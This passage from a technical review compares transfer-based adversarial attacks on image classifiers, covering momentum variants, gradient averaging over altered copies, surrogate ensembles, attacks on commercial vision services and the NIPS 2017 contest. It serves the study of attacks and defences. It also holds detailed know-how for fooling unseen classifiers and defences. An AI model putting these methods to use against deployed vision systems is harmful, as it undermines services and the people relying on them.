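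The two studies disagree even where their networks are similar. With a ResNet as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, FGSM scored 35.0% in the 2017 study and 32.8% in the 2026 study, while MI-FGSM scored 53.6% and 37.4%. MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM therefore fell from 18.6 points to 4.6. The studies used ResNets of different depths, as well as different images and weights, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

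The gain from momentum is even smaller when the plain attack is stronger. Zhao and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps and the momentum attacks for ten. They also tested the two "look-ahead" variants of momentum, NI and PI, which the next part explains. The last column converts their distortion measure into a root-mean-square change per pixel value, in brightness levels, with a maximum of 16.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ViT | Typical change |
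|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6 | 79.6 | 72.7 | 21.2 | 10.0 |
| MI | 55.8 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 31.4 | 14.6 |
| NI | 60.4 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 31.1 | 12.7 |
| PI | 66.0 | 92.1 | 87.7 | 33.3 | 12.8 |

On average, MI's success rate is 8.5 points higher than PGD's, and MI uses a fifth as many gradients. The increase in success is much less than a doubling.

Results for momentum against NRP, another network that cleans the image, are contradictory. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, 78.9% of PGD's images got past NRP, but only 49.4% of MI's did. In the 2026 benchmark, momentum raised success against NRP from 42.3% to 58.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that NRP works better against smooth perturbations than fine-grained ones because its designers trained it on smooth ones. That would explain their result only if momentum made the perturbation smoother, and it doesn't explain the opposite result in the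 benchmark.

### Looking ahead: NI and PI

Ordinary momentum computes the gradient at the current image and then steps mostly in a direction that earlier gradients had already fixed. Nesterov's version, from the theory of optimisation, first jumps along the accumulated direction and computes the gradient there, so that it can correct the course before the step. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, built this into an attack called NI-FGSM. It is the same as MI-FGSM except that the surrogate's gradient comes from the look-ahead point

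$$x_t^{\mathrm{nes}} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t$$

In the two-pixel example, the running sum after two steps is (1.3, 0.1). NI-FGSM would compute its third gradient at a point 1.3 steps further along the first pixel and 0.1 steps further along the second. If the surrogate's loss has started to fall there, the new gradient points against the running sum before the attack overshoots.

On a full-sized image, the published NI-FGSM formula makes the look-ahead jump too small to have any effect. Inception-v3 normally takes an image with 268,203 values. If the absolute values of a normalised gradient add up to 1, their average is under four millionths, and with a step size of 1.6 levels the first jump moves a typical value by about six millionths of a level. Dividing the gradient by its *mean* absolute value makes the jump about as large as a step, and it leaves MI-FGSM unchanged because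 the signs of the sum stay the same. The measured differences between NI and MI suggest that the experiments used some such scaling. An implementation of NI-FGSM based on the formula alone may produce the same results as MI-FGSM.

Lin and colleagues found that NI-FGSM, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, fooled Inception-v4 on 52.6% of images, against 26.7% for FGSM, 20.7% for I-FGSM and 17.3% for PGD. Most of that gap comes from momentum, since MI-FGSM had already reached 48.8% with the same pair of architectures in the 2017 experiments, though on other images. In a separate test with 4 to 16 steps, NI-FGSM did better than MI-FGSM at equal step counts, so it needed fewer steps to reach the same success rate. In the 2026 benchmark, NI-FGSM leads MI-FGSM by 5.3 points on the three convolutional victims and by 1.8 on the transformers. Its lead is 8.6 points on VGG-16 and 1.5 on Inception-v3.

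The PI ("pre-gradient") variant jumps along only the previous step's gradient, not the whole running sum, then adds the gradient it finds there to the sum. Zhao and colleagues treated NI and PI as two ends of one scale and varied the number of past gradients in the jump from 1 to 100. Success fell as the number grew, and the best setting was 1, which is PI, probably because old gradients come from parts of the loss surface that the attack has already left. The 2026 benchmark uses the label PI-FGSM for an unrelated "patch-wise" attack, so its figures under that name do not apply to the pre-gradient variant.

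PI's average lead over MI in the table above is 7 points, but it nearly disappears when Li and colleagues add each optimiser to the random image changes in TA-Bench's strongest combination. The victims' average accuracy was 42.42% with PI, 42.45% with NI and 42.46% with MI. An attacker who already varies the image at each step therefore gains almost nothing by choosing among the three. The random changes may have the same effect as the look-ahead, since both take the gradient at a point other than the current image.

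### When more steps stop helping

Dong and colleagues ran I-FGSM and MI-FGSM for one to ten steps, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. With one step, both attacks are identical to FGSM. As the number of steps rose, I-FGSM's success on the victims gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

Zhao and colleagues ran the attacks for up to 100 steps, again using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, against ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. The success rates of MI, NI and PI peaked at about ten steps, then stayed level or fell. NI outperformed MI only in the early steps. Momentum therefore delays the decline seen with I-FGSM but does not prevent it.

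The near-tie in TA-Bench comes from runs of 100 steps, long past the point where momentum alone stops improving, so it does not rule out a difference at ten steps. However, TA-Bench's smaller budget and random changes to the image may shift that point.

### Why does it work?

Dong and colleagues offer several explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven. They measured the similarity between successive perturbations and found MI-FGSM's direction steadier than I-FGSM's. This confirms little more than that the method works as designed, because summing gradients steadies the direction whether or not that helps against a victim. With a decay factor of 1, the running sum at step ten is the sum at step nine plus one new term. Even if the ten gradients were equally long and completely unrelated, the cosine similarity between these two sums would be about 0.95, where 1 means identical directions.

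They also argue that the steadier direction lets the attack escape poor local optima, which are small regions of high loss peculiar to the surrogate. Neither they nor Lin and colleagues examined the loss surface to check this. The related claim that momentum reduces overfitting largely restates the result, which is that both attacks fool the surrogate on nearly every image but MI-FGSM fools other models more often. The falling curve for I-FGSM is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems, because the step size shrank as the number of steps grew, and reversals of sign may have shrunk the perturbation as well. The late decline in the tests by Zhao and colleagues fits overfitting better, since the size of the perturbation can change little once pixels are near their limits.

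Both groups also compare attacking a classifier to training one. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, the altered image to the weights, and the victims to the test data. Methods that help networks generalise should then help attacks transfer, so Lin and colleagues proposed trying Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight. AI-FGTM later used Adam but performs worse than MI-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark, so the comparison with training is a poor way to predict which optimiser will produce attacks that transfer.

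Dong and colleagues also mention in passing that steadier steps may make the whole perturbation larger. In the two-pixel example, I-FGSM ends at (3, 1) and MI-FGSM at (3, 3), within the same budget. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, using a budget of 16 levels. They found a root-mean-square change of about 7 levels for PGD and about 12 for the momentum and Nesterov versions. FGSM's change is about 16.

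Chen and colleagues ran seven optimisers on four surrogates and measured the average error rate of nine victims. In one experiment, they added a term to the loss that rewards larger changes and stopped each attack at the same surrogate loss as before. Transfer improved in every case. In another, they tuned each attack until its typical change was 15 levels, and the differences between optimisers nearly disappeared. These experiments are the most direct test of any of the explanations, because they varied the size of the change instead of only observing it.

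This evidence has limits. At 15 levels out of 16, the mean squared change is already 88% of its maximum, so the attacks can differ in little except the signs they choose. The momentum update they describe also steps along the accumulated gradient rather than its sign, so it is not quite MI-FGSM. In their first experiment, where all attacks stopped at the same surrogate loss, plain gradient descent produced larger changes than momentum and transferred better. Momentum's advantage evidently depends on how long the attack runs and how it turns a gradient into a step.

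Size also cannot account for everything. FGSM makes the largest change the budget allows, yet MI-FGSM beat it by 24 points in the 2017 experiments and by a few points in 2026. Dong and colleagues found the same order when they capped the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The one-step attack used up the whole allowance, the momentum attack could not exceed it, and the momentum attack still transferred better. In the results of Zhao and colleagues, NI and PI change pixel values less than MI and transfer better on the convolutional victims. (On a learned measure of visible difference, the three are about equal, and all are more visible than PGD.)

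Two effects together best explain these results. Momentum makes the perturbation larger than I-FGSM's, which probably explains much of its gain over the plain attack. It also uses gradients from several points, so it chooses better signs than FGSM, and this must explain its gain over FGSM. Separating the two effects cleanly would require comparing I-FGSM and MI-FGSM images with the same typical change, well below the maximum.

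### Single-step attacks on commercial services

The experiments so far all used victims trained on the same ImageNet data as the surrogates. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) instead attacked four commercial vision services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They concluded that single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones, which might seem to be evidence against momentum.

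The attacker in this study knew neither the services' networks nor their training data. Mao and colleagues trained surrogates on ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 images each. For a second task, gender classification, they trained surrogates on photographs of faces. They varied the architecture, depth, use of public weights and training data, for 180 combinations of surrogate and attack. They altered 200 images under every combination, which made 36,000 altered images per task.

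These services return several labels from their own long lists. For a picture of a baseball, a service might return "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". The researchers therefore decided by hand which of each service's labels fitted each of their ten classes. They counted an attack as successful if the service returned no fitting label above a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two. The success rates do not subtract errors on the original images, so the differences between attacks are more informative than the rates themselves.

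In a regression on the results for ResNet surrogates, FGSM is 7.0 percentage points above PGD in object classification. With VGG surrogates the gap is 15.3 points. In a second pair of attacks, which push the image towards the surrogate's least likely class, the single-step attack leads by a similar 7.6 points. In gender classification FGSM leads PGD by 2 to 4 points. However, R-FGSM, a single-step attack that adds a random perturbation before its gradient step, did no better than PGD on objects.

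Mao and colleagues infer that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable information a surrogate can give. Another of their experiments, which used no gradients, points to the size of the perturbation instead. They added random noise of plus or minus 0.1 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and drew up to 1,000 samples per image until one fooled the surrogate.

| Service | Average of all attacks | FGSM (regression estimate) | Random noise |
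|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 26.9 | 36.7 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 14.0 | 25.4 |

The estimates for FGSM are for a ResNet trained from scratch on the unmodified images. Noise of this strength, about 25/255, did better on every service. Across all the altered images, success correlated above 0.8 with the overall length of the perturbation, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any pixel. The single-step attacks may therefore have done better mainly because they change more of the image. R-FGSM is consistent with this explanation, since its random part presumably cancels some of the gradient step.

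None of the nine attacks in the study uses momentum. They are FGSM, R-FGSM, PGD, the least-likely-class pair, DeepFool, a universal perturbation for all images, and two attacks that search for the smallest successful change. The finding about single steps therefore applies to iterative attacks without momentum. If perturbation size alone determined success on such services, MI-FGSM should rank between PGD and FGSM. In the laboratory tests it usually outperforms both, and only a test against the services could show which pattern holds there.

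## Averaging gradients over altered copies of the image

Momentum adds up gradients from images that lie along one path, each only a step from the last. A larger group of refinements uses gradients from points further apart. At every step, the attacker makes altered copies of the current image, computes the surrogate's gradient for each, and steps along the average. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the goal as raising the *expected* loss over random alterations, where the plain attack raises the loss on a single image. With N copies, the averaged gradient is

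$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_t} L\big(f(T_k(x_t)), y\big)$$

where T_k is the k-th alteration, such as a random resize. Backpropagation runs through the alteration as well as the network, so each gradient refers to the pixels of the current image x_t and not to those of the copy. The attacker then puts the average into the MI-FGSM update in place of the single gradient, as *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) does. Each step now costs N gradients instead of one.

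### What averaging removes

A surrogate's gradient has a part that other networks share and a part specific to the surrogate, and the second part causes the attack to overfit to the surrogate. If that part varies randomly between altered copies of the image, averaging the gradients over N copies shrinks it by a factor of √N and leaves the shared part unchanged.

If the shared part at one pixel is 0.2 and the peculiar part follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single gradient has the sign of the shared part 58% of the time. Averaging over five copies raises this to 67%, over 20 to 81% and over 100 to 98%, so the first 19 extra copies help more than the next 80. Because the attack uses only signs, these percentages are also the chances of moving the pixel in the direction that works on other networks.

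The alterations must be strong enough to change the part of the gradient that is peculiar to the surrogate, because averaging does not remove what every copy's gradient shares. They must also be mild enough for the surrogate to recognise the object.

Another explanation for this effect is based on the shape of the loss surface. If the victim's surface is like the surrogate's with the peaks slightly moved, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may have a low loss on the victim, while an image on a broad plateau probably still has a high one. Averaging favours plateaus because a narrow peak adds little to the mean loss around it. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* adds that the plateau must be high as well as flat.

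### Resizing, shifting, scaling and mixing

The oldest of these attacks, DI (diverse inputs), makes one randomly resized and padded copy of the image per step by default, so it takes no more compute than MI-FGSM. Any averaging of gradients happens across steps, through momentum.

TI (translation invariance) shifts the image by a few pixels. Its usual implementation assumes that shifting an image shifts its gradient by the same amount. Under that assumption, the attacker can get the average over many shifts by convolving one gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which blurs it. Li and colleagues shifted the images themselves in their tests because this is more effective than the blur.

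SI (scale invariance) and Admix compute several gradients per step by default. Admix mixes in a picture from another class but keeps the original label, and it normally applies SI's scaling as well.

### Variance tuning and the search for flat regions

The other family leaves the image's geometry alone and takes gradients at random points around it. Variance tuning, the core of VMI-FGSM, starts from the difference between the mean gradient in the neighbourhood and the gradient at the image itself:

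$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla L\big(f(x + r_k), y\big) - \nabla L\big(f(x), y\big)$$

Here r_k is random noise. The inventors call V the gradient variance, although it is a difference and not a variance in the statistical sense. According to *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021), the attack corrects the current gradient with the value of V from the *previous* step:

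$$\nabla L\big(f(x_t), y\big) + V(x_{t-1})$$

The delay matters because using V from the current step would cancel the gradient at the image and leave the plain average over the neighbours. Wang and colleagues print the formula with the current step's V. Li and colleagues tested essentially the same plain average as a control for variance tuning, and it beat the original, so the simpler average is probably the better attack.

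PGN (penalising gradient norm) aims at flat regions directly. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, subtract a penalty from the loss that grows with the length of its gradient, since a long gradient means a steep surface. The exact gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive, so they approximate it with a difference between two ordinary gradients. At a random point x′ near the image, the result is

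$$(1-\delta)\,\nabla L(x') + \delta\,\nabla L(x^*)$$

where x* lies a short distance from x′ in the direction that lowers the loss. With their setting of δ = 0.5, this is the mean of two nearby gradients. PGN averages it over 20 random points, so it is close to an average over 40 neighbours.

The printed algorithm has the same scaling problem as NI-FGSM. It divides the gradient by its L1 norm when placing x*, which puts x* almost exactly on x′. A literal implementation would compute nearly the same 20 gradients twice.

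Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, avoid the second gradient. Their attack, which the 2026 benchmark lists as MEF (maximin expected flatness), also samples 20 points. It shifts each point by 2.4 brightness levels towards lower loss, estimating the direction from gradients kept from the two previous steps. It then increases the mean loss over the shifted points minus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. They set this multiple to only about 0.0006, so the mean loss dominates. They acknowledge that the theory connecting flatness to transfer is still undeveloped.

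The neighbourhoods sampled in these attacks are large. With a perturbation budget of 16 levels, VMI samples within 24 levels of the image, MEF within 32 and PGN within 48. The argument for PGN concerns a small radius, but the radius it uses is three times the perturbation budget.

### The benchmark scores and their cost

The 2026 benchmark ran all these attacks on ResNet-50 for ten steps. Wang and colleagues do not report how much computation the attacks need, but recommend that future studies do. The counts below come from the attacks' usual settings. DEM averages over several resized copies, much as DI would if it used more than one copy per step.

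| Attack | Average over 13 models | Without the surrogate | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 | 1 |
| TI | 38.8 | 33.9 | 1 (blurred) |
| SI | 47.9 | 43.5 | several |
| DI | 49.6 | 45.6 | 1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7 | 48.8 | 21 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 53.0 | several |
| DEM | 68.1 | 65.5 | several |
| PGN | 70.6 | 68.2 | 40 |
| MEF | 77.5 | 75.7 | 20 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 90.4 | N_e × N_p + 1 |

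Without the surrogate, DI gains 12.4 points over MI-FGSM without computing more gradients. VMI gains another 3.3 points but needs 21 times as many gradients. MEF scores higher than PGN, though it uses 200 gradients per image and PGN uses 400.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPS, the most successful of these attacks. OPS combines the two families by applying transformations to randomly perturbed copies of the image. One can also think of each transformation followed by the surrogate as another surrogate classifier. OPS fools the vision transformer ViT on 90.6% of images, compared with 68.4% for MEF and 14.5% for MI-FGSM.

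In the version of OPS that *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) combines with its own update rule, each step computes a gradient for each of N_p transformations of N_e random perturbations, plus one at the unaltered image. If N_e and N_p were both ten, each step would take 101 gradients, five times MEF's count. Guo and colleagues claim that OPS needs less computation than earlier attacks and succeeds more often, but the benchmark cannot confirm the claim about computation.

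Other attacks in the benchmark help to separate the effect of flatness from that of averaging. GNP penalises the length of the gradient, like PGN, but doesn't sample many neighbours. Its average success rate, excluding the surrogate, is 38.9%, which is 5.8 points above MI-FGSM. GRA averages gradients over a neighbourhood without a penalty and reaches 65.4%, within three points of PGN. In a separate test by Ge and colleagues, adding the penalty raised success by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. The penalty therefore seems to add a few points, and most of PGN's gain probably comes from averaging over a wide neighbourhood.

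### Five copies each

Admix is 7.4 points above DI in the benchmark, but DI used one altered copy per step and Admix used several. Zhao and colleagues gave every attack in this group the same number of copies. The table shows the attacks' success rates with five copies, 50 steps and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. VT is variance tuning without momentum.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ViT | Input diversity |
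|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 69.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 36.9 | 0.23 |
| TI | 63.0 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 34.5 | 0.0017 |
| SI | 61.8 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 29.5 | 0.00039 |
| VT | 67.1 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 35.9 | 0.000091 |
| Admix | 53.4 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 26.5 | −0.035 |

DI, the oldest of these attacks, does best on every victim, and Admix, the newest, comes last. Averaged over the four victims, DI is 21.9 points above PGD and Admix only 8.2. A second experiment used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, with 1, 5 or 20 copies. More copies helped every attack, and DI and TI stayed ahead of the others at all three settings.

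The reversal is partly due to unequal copies, but Zhao and colleagues also ran Admix without SI's scaling. TI's ranking also depends on how it is implemented. In the benchmark, which lists the blurred version, TI averages 31.1% on the seven undefended victims, below MI-FGSM's 34.3%. Its overall average matches MI-FGSM's only because of its results on the defences. With several random copies per step, TI has to shift the images themselves, and it then does far better than the plain attack.

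To explain the ranking, Zhao and colleagues measured what they call input diversity. They altered 5,000 images ten times with each method and recorded the effect on the network's top logit, the score of the predicted class before conversion to a probability. They argue that more diverse inputs lead to better transfer. They also conclude that Admix does not preserve the label well, because it lowered this score.

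The measure explains less than it seems to. It ranks VT below SI, but VT beats SI on all four victims. It also appears to average the signed changes in the score, so an alteration that raised the score on half the images and lowered it on the other half would get a value near zero, however varied its effects. By absolute size, Admix's value is the second largest of the five. DI's lead in success rates is solid, but a measure of how much the *gradients* differ between copies would test the explanation better.

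### One altered copy per step

TA-Bench removed the difference in computation another way, by making only one altered copy per step in its search for the strongest combination of simple refinements. Adding more kinds of alteration usually strengthened the attack, but SI and Admix were exceptions.

Adding SI or Admix to the best combination weakened the attack. The victims' accuracy rose from 42.42% to 43.12% with SI and to 44.11% with Admix, which includes SI. Li and colleagues suggest that scaling or mixing an image that has already had patches dropped changes it so much that it no longer resembles anything the network was trained on. They kept each method's default settings, so a milder version of SI or Admix might still help. With a single copy, SI also loses the averaging over several scales it normally relies on.

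Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with MEF, an attack that already averages 20 gradients. On three undefended victims, MEF alone averaged 88.5% success. Adding DI raised this by only 1.8 points, to 90.3%. SI added 2.3 points and Admix 0.7, while TI lowered the average by 3.3. The "A plus B against B" problem arises here too, because comparing the combination only with DI alone, which averaged 67.1%, would show a 23-point gain and hide how little DI adds to MEF. The small gains suggest that transformations and nearby points remove much the same quirks.

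### How much is method, and how much is computation?

Some of the progress since momentum was introduced clearly comes from better methods. DI improves on MI-FGSM, and TA-Bench's best combination improves on the plain attack, both without computing extra gradients per step.

Success also depends on which averaging attack is used. Qiu and colleagues compared several with 20 samples each, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and six other undefended networks as victims. MEF had an average success rate of 89.3% and VMI 70.9%, with almost the same amount of computation. PGN reached 86.7% with twice as many gradients as MEF. RAP, which searches for the worst point in the neighbourhood at each step, reached 77.5%, although its settings imply about 3,400 gradients per image, compared with 200 for MEF. VMI's lower success may partly come from its narrower neighbourhood, since MEF's success kept rising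 until the sampling radius reached 32 levels.

In the benchmark, the gap between DI and DEM shows most clearly how much extra computation helps. Averaging over several resized copies raises the success rate from 45.6% to 65.5%, excluding the surrogate. DEM also varies the resizing factors, so the 20-point gain is not due only to the number of copies. The gain puts DEM ahead of VMI and Admix. PGN leads DEM by only 2.7 points, compared with 22.6 over DI.

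On these figures, of the roughly 43 points that MEF gains over MI-FGSM, about 12 come from varying the image without extra computation, 20 from averaging more copies, and 10 from choosing better points for the gradients. These shares are approximate because they depend on the order of the comparisons and on how many copies DEM used. They suggest that extra computation accounts for nearly half of the gain. No similar estimate is possible for the further 15 points that separate OPS from MEF.

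The missing comparison would give every attack the same total number of gradients per image and plot success against that total. It would need to include PGN, MEF and OPS, as well as DI, plain averaging over noisy copies, and TA-Bench's best combination with several copies per step. Zhao et al. and Qiu et al. both found that success was still rising at the largest number of copies they considered practical, so a ranking at one default setting can change when a weaker attack gets more copies.

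## Attacking several surrogate networks at once

An *ensemble attack* computes gradients on several surrogates together to find one change to the image that fools them all. Averaging gradients over altered copies of an image on a single surrogate cannot remove a quirk of that network that affects every copy, but a second network with different weights has different quirks. The attack requires one gradient per network at every step.

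Dong and colleagues give the usual explanation for why an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. The change to the image may follow a direction that misleads networks for this task in general, rather than exploit a peculiarity of one network. They compare attacking more surrogates to training a network on more data.

Selection could produce a similar pattern, but it cannot explain most of the gain from ensembles. Some images are easier to attack than others, so an image that fools three networks is probably an easy one and would fool a fourth more often anyway. But iterative attacks fool their surrogates on nearly every image, whether they use one network or several, so the victim receives almost the same set of images either way.

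### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

A network converts its logits (the raw class scores) into probabilities with the softmax function, and the loss depends on the probability of the true class. The attacker can combine K networks at three points in this calculation. Let l_k(x) be the logits of network k, p_k(y|x) its probability for the true class, and w_k its weight, normally 1/K. The combined loss is one of these:

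$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y|x)$$

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k(x)\Big)_y$$

$$J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_k(y|x)$$

The choice of how to combine the networks determines how much each one contributes to the gradient. For example, with two classes, network A might give the true class a probability of 0.99 and network B might give it 0.50. The *margin*, which is the true class's logit minus the other class's logit, is then 4.60 for A and 0 for B. The weight on a network is the rate at which the combined loss rises as that network's margin falls.

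- For losses, the weight is half of one minus the network's probability, which is 0.005 for A and 0.25 for B.
- For probabilities, it is half of p(1 − p) divided by the average probability of 0.745, which is 0.007 for A and 0.17 for B.
- For logits, the average margin is 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.909. Both networks get half of one minus that probability, or 0.046.

The attack takes the sign of the combined gradient, so only the ratio between the two weights matters. This ratio is 50 to 1 in B's favour when combining losses, 25 to 1 for probabilities, and 1 to 1 for logits. With losses or probabilities, the early steps therefore depend almost entirely on B, which is already undecided, and the confident network has little effect.

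The difference between the rules changes once the attack has fooled B. Suppose B's probability for the true class has fallen to 0.01 while A's is still 0.99.

| Average of | Weights on A and B when B is at 0.50 | Weights on A and B when B is at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.005 and 0.25 | 0.005 and 0.495 |
| Probabilities | 0.007 and 0.17 | 0.010 and 0.010 |
| Logits | 0.046 and 0.046 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

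Loss averaging now weights B 99 times as heavily as A, even though B already gives the wrong answer and A does not. Probability averaging weights the two equally at this point and would shift towards A if B's probability fell further. It eventually focuses on the confident network, but a ten-step attack leaves few steps for that.

With more than two classes, logit averaging also pushes all the networks towards the same wrong classes, whereas loss averaging pushes each network towards the wrong class it scores highest.

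Some networks can influence the attack more than others even when their logits have equal weights. Each weight multiplies the gradient of a network's margin with respect to the pixels, and some networks have much larger gradients than others. If a small change to the image moves network A's margin ten times as far as network B's, A will dominate the sum. This matters most when the ensemble includes an adversarially trained network, because its training makes its scores less sensitive to small changes in the image.

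### From one surrogate to three

Liu and colleagues introduced the ensemble attack in the 2017 paper *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, which also questioned whether similar weights explain transfer. According to both Dong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, the attack averaged the surrogate networks' predicted probabilities.

Dong and colleagues compared all three ways of combining networks in their study of momentum. They held out each of their four undefended networks in turn as the victim and attacked the other three together, with the same budget and number of steps as in their main experiments. The table averages the success rates over the four victims. Its first column of figures repeats the averages for a single surrogate.

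| Attack | One surrogate | Three, losses | Three, probabilities | Three, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.6 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| I-FGSM | 24.2 | 49.8 | 50.8 | 57.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 52.4 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 78.8 |

Averaging logits worked best for every attack and every victim. Dong and colleagues suggest that logits carry finer detail about the networks' outputs, but the unequal weights in the two-class example are a more specific explanation. On the surrogates themselves, I-FGSM succeeded 95.5% of the time with averaged losses and 99.7% with averaged logits, as one would expect if averaging losses gave the confident networks too little weight.

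Adding two surrogate networks improves MI-FGSM by 26 points, while the choice of how to combine the networks makes a difference of 6. I-FGSM gains even more from the extra networks, nearly 34 points. It transfers less well than FGSM with one surrogate but far better with three. This supports the view that I-FGSM overfits to a single surrogate, since adding networks removes the disadvantage without any change to the steps. Three surrogates without momentum (57.8%) also beat one with momentum (52.4%).

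Part of the ensemble's advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to guess which surrogate suits the victim. But an attacker who knew the best of the three single surrogates for each victim would still reach only about 59% with MI-FGSM, 19 points below the ensemble. The ensemble computes three times as many gradients, but more steps on one network would not have closed the gap, because MI-FGSM stops improving at about ten steps.

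Ensembles helped much less against adversarially trained victims. Dong and colleagues held out each of their three adversarially trained networks in turn and attacked the remaining six networks, which included the other two. MI-FGSM succeeded on 33.7% of images on average, compared with 17.0% from a single undefended surrogate. For I-FGSM, the figures were 15.7% and 7.0%.

Early results for targeted attacks were even worse. Dong and colleagues, citing Liu and colleagues, report that a targeted image made on a single ImageNet network cannot make another network give the chosen label. They therefore used only ensembles for targeted attacks, and raised the budget to 48/255, three times the usual. With six surrogates, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label on undefended held-out networks for 15.2% of images, and I-FGSM for 6.7%. Against adversarially trained networks, neither reached 1%.

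### The NIPS 2017 contest

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The attackers could not query the defences. The organisers used 5,000 new, secret images, split into batches of 100, and allowed 500 seconds per batch. For each batch, they drew the largest allowed change to a pixel from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. An attack's score was the share of images on which it fooled a defence, averaged over all defences.

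The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. A team that included Dong won both attack tracks by combining momentum with an ensemble. Its untargeted attack ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on a weighted average of the logits of eight networks, four ordinary and four adversarially trained. Seven networks had equal weight and the eighth had a quarter as much.

| Untargeted attack | Average score | Score against the hardest defence | Seconds per 100 images |
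|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 78.2 | 13.6 | 423 |
| Second place | 77.7 | 34.1 | 421 |
| Fourth place | 76.9 | 13.5 | 76 |
| FGSM baseline | 34.6 | 1.7 | 17 |

The winning attack more than doubled the baseline's score but took about 25 times as long. It beat the second-placed attack by only half a point, and the second-placed attack did much better against the defence that best resisted the winner. The contest shows that momentum and an ensemble make a strong attack together, but not how much each contributed.

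The scores are also an imperfect measure of transfer, because many defences probably contained networks that the winner had used as surrogates. The organisers chose ImageNet-style images partly so that teams could reuse existing classifiers, and their own baseline defence was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, a kind of network also used in the winning ensemble.

In the targeted track, the winning team reported seeing no transfer at all in targeted attacks, so it attacked a few networks that it expected the defences to use. It changed the networks and their weights with the perturbation budget. For budgets below 8/255, it attacked only Inception-v3, with a weight of one third, and the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, with a weight of two thirds. The team's attack scored 40.2%, against 20.0% for the best baseline. Most of that score must have come from guessing the defenders'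 networks correctly.

### Four surrogates in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested ensembles with the same images, budget and ten steps as their other attacks. They used MI-FGSM as the underlying attack and ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as the surrogates. The plain ensemble fools each surrogate more than 99% of the time. Its published average success rate of 66.8% includes these four models, and the average on the other nine is 52.2%.

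MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 alone averages 27.7% on the same nine models. Adding three more surrogates therefore raises the average by 24.5 points, not the 28.5 calculated from the published averages. On the four vision transformers, the average rises from 22.8% to 54.4%. This large gain is notable because all four surrogates are convolutional.

The gain is far less even across the five defences. The success rate rises from 17.9% to 63.0% against HGD and from 58.5% to 93.8% against NRP, the two cleaning networks. It rises by only 7.3 percentage points against the diffusion-based cleaner, 4.0 against random smoothing and 2.8 against the adversarially trained network.

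An attack can also use extra gradients on a single network. The table compares the ensemble with some of the benchmark's attacks that use ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, by their average success on the four transformers.

| Attack | Surrogates | Gradients per step | Success on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 22.8 |
| DI | 1 | 1 | 40.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 1 | 21 | 46.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 4 | 4 | 54.4 |
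| MEF | 1 | 20 | 81.6 |

The plain ensemble beats VMI-FGSM while using a fifth as many gradients. But MEF, a neighbourhood attack, beats the ensemble by 27 points using a single network. An attacker with plenty of computing time therefore does better by running MEF on one surrogate than by adding three networks and no other refinement.

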